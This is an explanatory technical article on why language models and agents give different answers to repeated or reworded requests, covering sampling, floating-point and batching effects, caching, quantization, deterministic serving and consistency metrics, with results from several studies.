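# Inconsistent Answers from Language Models in Agent Pipelines: Causes, Effects and Remedies

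## What repeated queries, agents and consistency mean

A language model can give two different answers to the same question. Often only the phrasing differs, but the difference can matter more when other software or a person acts on the answer. Diane Lin (2026), in *Why Your Agent Disagrees With Itself (And What To Do About It)*, gives an example from computer security, where a model sorts alerts for a human analyst. On one run, the model labels an alert about a failed Gmail login from a suspicious internet address as benign, and the analyst can ignore it. On the next run, it labels the same alert suspicious, and somebody has to investigate. Lin observes that customers who see both labels wonder which one to trust.

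### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again with the new token as part of its input, so one different token early on can change everything after it.

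Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case: a customer-support system with four possible next steps in a refund dispute. The model's scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. (They treat each step as a single token; in practice each would take several.) The probability of option $i$, with score $z_i$, is

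$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how far token choice departs from the most probable token. The same four scores give quite different odds at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

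The decoder chooses by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and checking which option's slice of the interval it lands in. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 selects looking up the order, while a draw of 0.7 selects escalating, because the first slice ends at 0.637. At temperature 0.5, both draws select looking up the order. Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so anyone who fixes its starting point and holds everything else equal can reproduce a sampled text exactly.

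A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. Hydari and Iqbal recommend interpreting the setting as removing only the random draw. Every other source of variation remains, including small numerical differences in how servers compute the scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' benchmark results still varied between runs at temperature zero. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, silently ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5. This is worse for an experimenter than an error, because the request succeeds and the reply contains no sign that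 the temperature had no effect.

### Agents and pipelines

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. In each round, as Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the surrounding software assembles an input from the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored memory and the list of available tools. The model generates text, and the software parses it as an action, such as a database query, and executes it. The result goes into the next round's input. A run is one complete execution of this process, and its trajectory is the ordered list of actions taken.

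A difference of a few tokens can therefore change what an agent does. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a data agent writes a query for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries can return different customers, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on the result. In its engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI company Anthropic notes that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound.

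A pipeline is a chain of steps, with or without a loop, in which the output of one model call becomes the input of the next step. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. Such handoffs also hide inconsistency. In the login alert example, if the next step closes every case labelled benign, it receives only the label, with no indication that a second run might have produced the opposite one.

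### Three ways of asking again

People speak loosely of asking a model the same thing twice, and they may mean any of three situations.

The strictest kind of repeated query uses the same prompt, instructions and settings each time and, for an agent, the same starting state in every tool and database. Any difference in the answer then comes from sampling, from the computation or from something the experimenter failed to hold fixed. The last is a concern with agents because a live web page or order database can change between runs.

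Rewording a question changes the input, so even a deterministic system could respond differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which ought to lead to the same action. The paper measures robustness to rewording by dividing the agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals, with the result capped at 1. This is a sensible measure of lost performance, but it can miss changed answers. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its accuracy doesn't change and the score is 1.

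When someone asks the same question again later in a conversation, it looks like a repeat to them, but the model's input now includes everything said in between, including its own earlier answer and any new documents or tool results. Hydari and Iqbal classify this as a change of context, so the call has not been repeated under the same conditions. They offer no experiment to support this point, but it follows directly from how a model takes its input. A changed answer may even be an improvement if the conversation has supplied a relevant fact.

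### Wording, substance and correctness

Lin counts differences in meaning between answers and ignores differences in wording. Answers with few words in common can still agree, while a single "not" can make nearly identical answers conflict. An evaluator extracts the part of each answer that matters, such as a verdict, a number or a tool call with its arguments, and compares those parts. The conference's written version of the talk, AI Engineer's *Why Your Agent Disagrees With Itself (And What To Do About It)* (2026), includes a short program that compares three verdicts on the login alert (benign, suspicious, benign), ignores the explanations and marks the alert for human review. Long free-form answers are harder to compare. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether two of them match, but Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders, so their judgments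 may vary too.

Measuring an agent's consistency also requires choosing which part of a run to compare. Two runs can differ at every step and still leave the world in the same state. They can also end with the same message that a flight is booked when only one of them has put a reservation in the airline's database. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, and for most purposes users care about the outcome.

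Consistency is the degree to which runs on the same question agree in substance, whether or not their answers are correct. A model that labels every login alert benign is perfectly consistent and misses every successful attack. Similarly, an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the highest score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency. If a question has a single right answer, conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may be right or wrong.

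### The measures

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which runs give the same answer. Some papers count pairs of runs, while others require all runs on an item to match. If three runs return the verdicts benign, suspicious and benign, one pair in three agrees, but the item fails the stricter test. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) uses the stricter test for two-option questions about invented words, with three rounds per question. GPT-4o gave unanimous replies on 32% of items in one experiment and 36% in another. Random answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, so these figures are not far above chance. A small model running locally with deterministic decoding reached only 49 to 58%. Identical inputs should have given 100%, so something besides sampling probably varied between rounds.

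Unanimity also becomes less likely with each additional run. If a model gives one of two verdicts 80% of the time, three runs will all match about 52% of the time and ten runs about 11%. Unanimity rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

A flip is a change in the final answer or decision between two runs, or between two versions of the same input. The flip rate is the share of questions on which this happens. For two runs, it equals one minus the agreement rate. The model just described would flip on 32% of questions when they were repeated unchanged. A 32% flip rate between two wordings would therefore be no evidence that wording matters, so a study of paraphrases also needs to count flips on the unchanged question.

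Two further measures concern success over several attempts. If a task succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, then:

- pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, is $1-(1-p)^k$;
- pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs succeed, is $p^k$.

Both measures equal plain accuracy when $k$ is 1 and diverge as $k$ increases. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as when a programmer can test several proposed fixes and keep the one that works. The other measure, the chance that every run succeeds, suits agents that deal with customers, who each expect the agent to work the first time.

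Confidence is a number meant to express how likely an answer is to be correct, and it can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. If it is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the proportion of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is no better than chance because it gives successes and failures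 the same score.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose every task in a test succeeds 90% of the time. The probability that a task succeeds on eight runs in a row, called pass^8, is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. Now suppose half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time. The average is still 90%, but pass^8 is the mean of 1 and $0.8^8$, or about 0.58. In the most uneven split with the same average, nine tasks in ten always succeed and the other always fails, so pass^8 is 0.9.

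| Success rates of the tasks | Average accuracy | pass^8 | Chance that two runs both succeed or both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Half at 100%, half at 80% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Nine in ten at 100%, one in ten at 0% | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With an average accuracy of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, and the average alone does not show where in that range a system falls. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore conclude in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators must compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall average to the eighth power instead gives 0.43 in all three rows.

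Real agents with similar average success rates can also differ widely in consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of runs and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 on 57.37%, but their pass^20 scores were 46.89% and 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, so its result never changed on about three-quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks, but it solved far more tasks at least once (93.89% against 71.01%). Which model is better therefore depends on whether someone will be available to retry failed runs.

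Another language model played the user in these tests, with some randomness in its replies, so the 20 runs combine plain repetition with some rewording. Li and colleagues also estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which tends to give too high a figure. The unbiased method calculates the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. For a task with 16 successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass^8 of 0.10, compared with 0.17 when the success rate is raised to the eighth power. When $k$ is 20, the unbiased figure is the share of tasks with a perfect record, which is still much higher for GPT-6 Astra (45.6%) than for Kimi-K3 (13.4%).

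Some researchers study inconsistency by analysing the computation itself to find out why identical requests produce different answers. Others repeat or reword single questions, run whole agents many times on one task, or alter a single step and record the decision that follows. Researchers also test whether confidence scores identify the errors, and try remedies such as voting among several answers. The evidence from working products is Lin's report on the security alerts.

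## Why identical requests produce different text

The simplest reason identical requests produce different text is that the decoder draws tokens at random. Besides temperature, two common settings affect the draw by limiting which tokens are eligible. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example at temperature 1, a top-p setting of 0.8 would leave only two options, and the decoder would look up the order about 76% of the time and escalate the case about 24% of the time.

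Fixing the seed, the starting point of the pseudo-random numbers, makes the draws repeatable only if the model computes the same probabilities each time. These probabilities often vary on a shared server, so neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero guarantees the same text there.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation: a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. When a result needs more digits than the format holds, the computer rounds it. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, illustrate the consequence with a sum that anyone can type into a programming language such as Python:

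$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 0.1. For the sum on the left, the computer has to store $10^{20} + 0.1$, which takes 22 significant digits, but Python's standard floating-point format holds about 16. The computer therefore rounds the 0.1 away, and subtracting $10^{20}$ leaves 0. On the right, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

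Most rounding errors are far smaller. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of the correct answer, zero. A language model computes its token scores through many sums over thousands of products, so adding the products in a different order can change the last digits of a score. Rounding alone does not explain why the order would change when the request stays the same.

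### The other requests on the server

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, but it typically does the sums behind a language model's token scores in a fixed order. Usually each core handles whole sums by itself, or the cores combine fixed portions of a sum in a fixed order. Some other GPU operations add results in whichever order the cores finish, so their totals can vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that such variation makes language models inconsistent, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit, although the calculation was both parallel and floating-point.

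The lab's own explanation starts with server load. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests have arrived. The GPU does the arithmetic with small programs called kernels. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core its own sums. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum across several cores and add the partial totals at the end, which is faster but changes the order of addition.

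The lab demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669.25, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gives the same result every time. The server therefore always produces the same outputs for the same set of requests, but each user controls only one request in the set. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

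To see how much this changes the text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that the batch-dependent kernels caused the variation.

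The count of 80 different strings doesn't show how often the answers disagreed. Both versions at the first split were true, because Queens is part of New York City.

### Near ties and number formats

At temperature zero, a small change in the scores changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which two runs of the same model on the same question diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

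A lead of six percentage points is a near tie here, because it corresponds to a gap of only 0.125 between the two scores. The model was computing in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have erased the lead.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often such flips happen. They ran the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, both individually and in batches of 32, and compared its preferred token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. At all 62, the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05, though only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. Repeating the individual runs changed nothing.

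Even rates this low affect many answers because each answer contains many tokens. If 0.5% of tokens flipped independently, a 200-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one flip. After a flip, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can be completely different. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), 24 of the 59 prompts whose answers diverged between number formats produced answers of different lengths, differing by up to 236 tokens.

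Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities themselves. They ran exam questions 50 times each alongside other randomly chosen questions, using four models and four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9, so the boundary is not sharp.) The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, and the difference came from the softmax function. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them is

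$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d(z_1 - z_2)} = p(1-p).$$

A change of 0.1 in the score gap moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, a probability of 0.9 by about 0.9 points, and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1 points.

A mid-range probability alone is not enough to cause a flip at temperature zero. A token with a probability of 0.7 whose only rival has 0.3 leads by 0.85 in score. Nearly all the flips that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded occurred at much smaller gaps, although one in a later test occurred at 0.875. The finding is more relevant when the decoder samples, because any shift in a token's probability then changes how likely it is to be chosen. Even then, a shift of a few percentage points is small compared with the randomness of sampling. Fu and colleagues tested only BF16, one processor at a time, and models of up to 12 billion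 parameters.

The effect can be more visible in benchmark scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

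The accuracy figure is large partly because the contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Models that do not write long reasoning varied by only 1.7 to 1.9 points on the contest, which fits the idea that a flip is more likely in a longer text.

These figures are for BF16. The alternatives are FP16, which keeps ten binary digits after the leading one, and FP32, which keeps 23. On the 500-problem test, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged somewhere among the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest differences between batched and unbatched scores were exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are $2^3$ and $2^{13}$, as expected, because FP16 keeps three more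 digits than BF16 and FP32 keeps 13 more than FP16.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision makes scores less reproducible when the decoder samples, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 30 contest problems and 16 sampled answers to each, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, and none of the spreads they measured under those conditions exceeded 1.9. With 64 answers to each problem, the DeepSeek model's scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

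Studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation, and there may be no general rule. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a difference of only 3% across batches of 2 to 64. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size changed the gap at any position. Where nothing changed, the software had apparently happened to choose the same order of addition. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would therefore wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

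### Stored computation and compressed models

A server can produce different texts for identical requests even if it handles one request at a time. When processing a prompt, a model computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses to process later tokens. A server with prefix caching stores these numbers and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. This avoids much repeated computation for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. However, the server then processes fewer tokens at once than it would without the cached numbers, which can change the order of addition.

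In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) isolated the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. The tests used 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model uses tools over several turns of conversation and makes about ten requests per task. With caching off, a second run reproduced every token and every recorded probability in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. Turning caching on changed the agent's output on 36 to 91% of tasks, depending on the combination.

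The effect was larger in models compressed by quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and is common among people who run models on their own machines. For Qwen2.5-7B on the serving program llama.cpp, Patodiya ran the tasks in ten random orders and found that caching changed the output on 37.4% of them with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. An earlier measurement in a single order gave 36.2% and 75.0%. The table also shows the effect on single questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and the typical change in the gap between the top two scores.

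| Weights | Agent tasks with changed text | Single questions with changed text | Median change in the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% | 0.14 |

Quantization could cause extra flips by creating more near ties or by making the caching disturbance larger. Near ties were only about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but the average disturbance was 4.9 times as large. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. The share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The kernels for compressed weights therefore cause most of the extra flips. Other serving programs use different kernels and may behave differently.

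These percentages count any difference in tokens, however trivial. Across 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics problems, caching changed whether the answer was correct only 20 times. Thirteen answers became correct and seven became wrong, a split that chance could easily produce. An initial count of these changes was about four times too high because the scoring program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. The models solved so few of the agent tasks (between 1.2% and 18.8%) that the experiment can't show whether caching affects success.

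*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison on the same mathematics problems, using the serving program vLLM. Caching changed the text on 34 to 47% of prompts, again with little effect on average accuracy. Patodiya measured 3.5% for 16-bit weights on llama.cpp. The models and software differed, so the rate on one system does not reliably predict the rate on another.

When Patodiya restored the server's cache to the same state before each test, every answer repeated exactly, although cached and uncached answers still differed from each other. Identical requests can therefore produce different text when the cache's state differs, and that state depends on what the server did earlier. llama.cpp also keeps a second cache of whole conversations, which is on by default. Two identical passes through the 80 tasks differed on 31 tasks with this cache on and on one with it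 off.

Speculative decoding, another way to save time, has a similar effect. A small model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which again changes how many tokens the main model processes together. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four tokens at a time in BF16 changed 60% of temperature-zero outputs within 128 tokens.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The most direct remedy is to keep the order of addition constant. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests are in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that need such kernels because they involve long sums.

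- Normalization rescales a list of numbers by their average size. A batch-invariant kernel keeps each list's sum on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles one kernel and uses it for batches of every size. This version ran about 20% slower than the standard library, which picks the fastest method for each size.
- Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because its sum grows with the text. To share the work among cores, software might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces changes with the load. The lab fixes the size of the pieces instead, so that 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also arranges stored and new keys and values in the same layout, so that caching doesn't change the order either.

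In the lab's speed test, one GPU produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the usual kernels. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first. After the lab improved its attention kernel, it took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the usual kernels.

SGLang, another open-source serving program, reduced this slowdown. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), from SGLang's developers, describes tests that sent the same prompts in varying batches. A single prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, while every prompt gave only one in deterministic mode. The slowdown averaged 34.35% with the two faster attention kernels and ranged from 24% to 46% depending on the length of the texts. At launch, LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Patodiya points out that the speed tests ran with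 prefix caching off, so the slowdown could be different for agents, which rely heavily on caching.

Computing in FP32 makes flips rare without controlling the order of addition, but according to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, they propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when it was used. It does not reduce computation, because the arithmetic is still 32-bit.

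Using FP32 for only part of the calculation gives mixed results. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports an attempt to make outputs agree across number formats by recalculating only the leading candidates' scores in FP32. Agreement rose by 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B but did not rise for a Qwen model. Extending FP32 to earlier parts of the calculation reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

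Another option is to run the fast kernels and repeat a step deterministically only when the top two token scores are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe a method that does this, called MarginGate. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made whole answers repeatable while rechecking 18.56% of steps.

All of these methods add work every time the model runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead, with extra training that widens the gap between its two highest scores, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$. They minimised

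$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual training loss, which rewards predicting the correct token, $m$ is the gap they want and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is zero wherever the gap already exceeds $m$. They set $m$ to twice $Q$, the size that 99.9% of the measured disturbances stay below, on the grounds that the leading score might fall by $Q$ while its rival rises by $Q$. This seems to count the same effect twice, since they measured $Q$ on the gap itself, where a margin of $Q$ would already be enough. In their experiments, though, twice $Q$ gave the best trade-off for four of the first six models they tried.

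On the mathematics problems, the training cut flips by 35%, from 197 to 128, and lowered the share of answers that diverged between batched and unbatched runs from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.06%. Training with smaller margins lowered accuracy by as little as 1.3 percentage points, but it also prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips happened at gaps of the same size as before, so training made near ties rarer but didn't make the remaining ones less likely to flip. Training on mathematics didn't reduce divergence on programming problems, and all the trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters. Batch-invariant kernels are a better remedy because they remove the divergence entirely, though they run more slowly.

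A fix that adds less delay may be enough for the variation that caching causes. Patodiya found that switching off llama.cpp's second cache removed nearly all the differences between repeated passes and raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Making cached answers match uncached ones required turning off prefix caching, which raised the time to 0.871 seconds.

### What a repeatable answer is worth

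Deterministic serving guarantees the same text only for exactly the same input on the same set-up. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a kernel that always repeats its result may give a different one on another GPU or software version. The guarantee also no longer applies if the input changes at all, such as when a user rewords the question or an agent's prompt contains a new time or tool result.

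A repeatable answer may also be wrong. Suppose a model that samples its answers labels a malicious login alert suspicious on 60% of runs and benign on the rest. Deterministic decoding makes it give one of those labels every time. If that label is benign, rerunning the model repeats the mistake and hides the disagreement that might have warned an analyst. Patodiya's mathematics results are consistent with this. The cached and uncached versions each repeated their answers exactly, and neither was detectably more accurate than the other.

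Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal. A language model assigns different probabilities to a range of possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides that range. They report that testing one deterministic answer per question makes models look more dependable than they are, because it misses failures that appear when testers reword the prompts or draw several samples. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also lose accuracy if every attempt is the same. In safety testing, a single run will probably miss a harmful answer that has a one in a thousand chance of appearing, but that answer will appear regularly once a product has many users.

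These are good reasons for testers to draw many samples, but they are mostly objections to temperature zero, not to repeatable arithmetic. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at higher temperatures. It accepts a seed with each request, and LMSYS explains that the same input and seed always give the same text. A tester can use 1,000 seeds to explore the range of answers and then reproduce any one.

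Rounding differences are also a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. In the Feynman test, the mechanism implies that "Queens" and "New York City" had nearly equal scores when the answers split, yet 992 of 1,000 answers chose "Queens". That ratio reflects the batches the server happened to form. Sampling at temperature 1 would have produced the two options in roughly the proportions the model assigned them.

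Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental numerical differences, and they describe three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time, distributional reproducibility means each possible answer keeps the same frequency, and semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same. They want developers to prioritize the last two, but call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits.

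This variation makes agents harder to debug. If an agent issues a wrong refund and an engineer replays the logged request, the server may produce a different answer because its cache or its other traffic has changed. The engineer then can't tell whether a fix worked. Patodiya adds that an auditor can't confirm a logged output by sending the input again, and that the result of comparing two prompts at different times on a shared server also depends on the server's other traffic. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for diagnosis, with recorded tool results in place of live ones, but they don't conclude that deployed agents should always run that way.

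Identical arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Often one program generates the answers and another does the learning, and small numerical differences between them lead them to assign different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left in place, but ran smoothly with either a statistical correction or identical arithmetic in both programs.

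Operators who can't use deterministic serving can still record the information needed to investigate a failure. Patodiya suggests logging the serving program and its version, the weight format, the cache settings and the number of cached tokens each request reused. llama.cpp included that number in every response, but the tested version of vLLM left the field empty even when its cache was working.

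## Experiments that repeat or reword single questions

Random sampling and rounding can change an answer only if the model gives some probability to a different one. How often the answer changes depends on how evenly the model divides its probability. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $q$ be the probability that a run ends with the first. Two independent runs disagree if one gives the first answer and the other gives the second. This can happen in either order, so the probability of disagreement is

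$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, two runs will disagree 49.5% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses. With a 99% to 1% split, the disagreement rate falls to about 2%.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Two runs disagree | At least nine of ten runs match |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 3% |
| 70% | 42% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 74% |
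| 99% | 2% | 99.6% |

These probabilities are for whole answers, not single tokens. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, $q$ is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in the first answer.

### Asking the same question ten times

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested how often models give the same answer when a question is repeated. They asked each question ten times at each of three temperatures. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, on general knowledge, and MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. The table shows the MMLU-Redux results for three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, followed by three medium-sized ones.

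| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Consistent but wrong at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 22% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 74% | 49% | 34% | 33% |
| mixtral-8x7b-instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% | 29% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 98% | 96% | 94% | 18% |
| qwen2-5-72b-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 15% |

Average accuracy barely reflected the inconsistency between repetitions. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered only half the questions consistently, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.3 percentage points across the ten repetitions.

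The last column shows that repeating an answer does not prove it correct. Mixtral was the most consistent of the six models, yet it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on 29% of questions. BioMistral-7B, a small model with extra medical training, was consistent on 75% of the medical questions at temperature 0.3, but only about a third of those consistent answers were right.

Raising the temperature made consistent answers less common but, on MMLU-Redux, more likely to be correct. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, the share of consistent answers that were correct rose from 73% at temperature 0.3 to 86% at 1.0. This is probably because a higher temperature makes the options' probabilities more even, so the model still gives nine matching answers only when one option is much more probable than the others. On MedQA, the same change left the accuracy of most models' consistent answers unchanged or lowered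 it. A high probability for one option is therefore useful evidence that the answer is correct only if the model is reasonably accurate on the subject.

Pinhanez and colleagues interpret nine matches in ten as evidence that a model would repeat its answer 99% of the time. This is too generous because, as the first table shows, a model that gives the same answer only 90% of the time passes this test on about three questions in four, and two of its runs give different answers 18% of the time.

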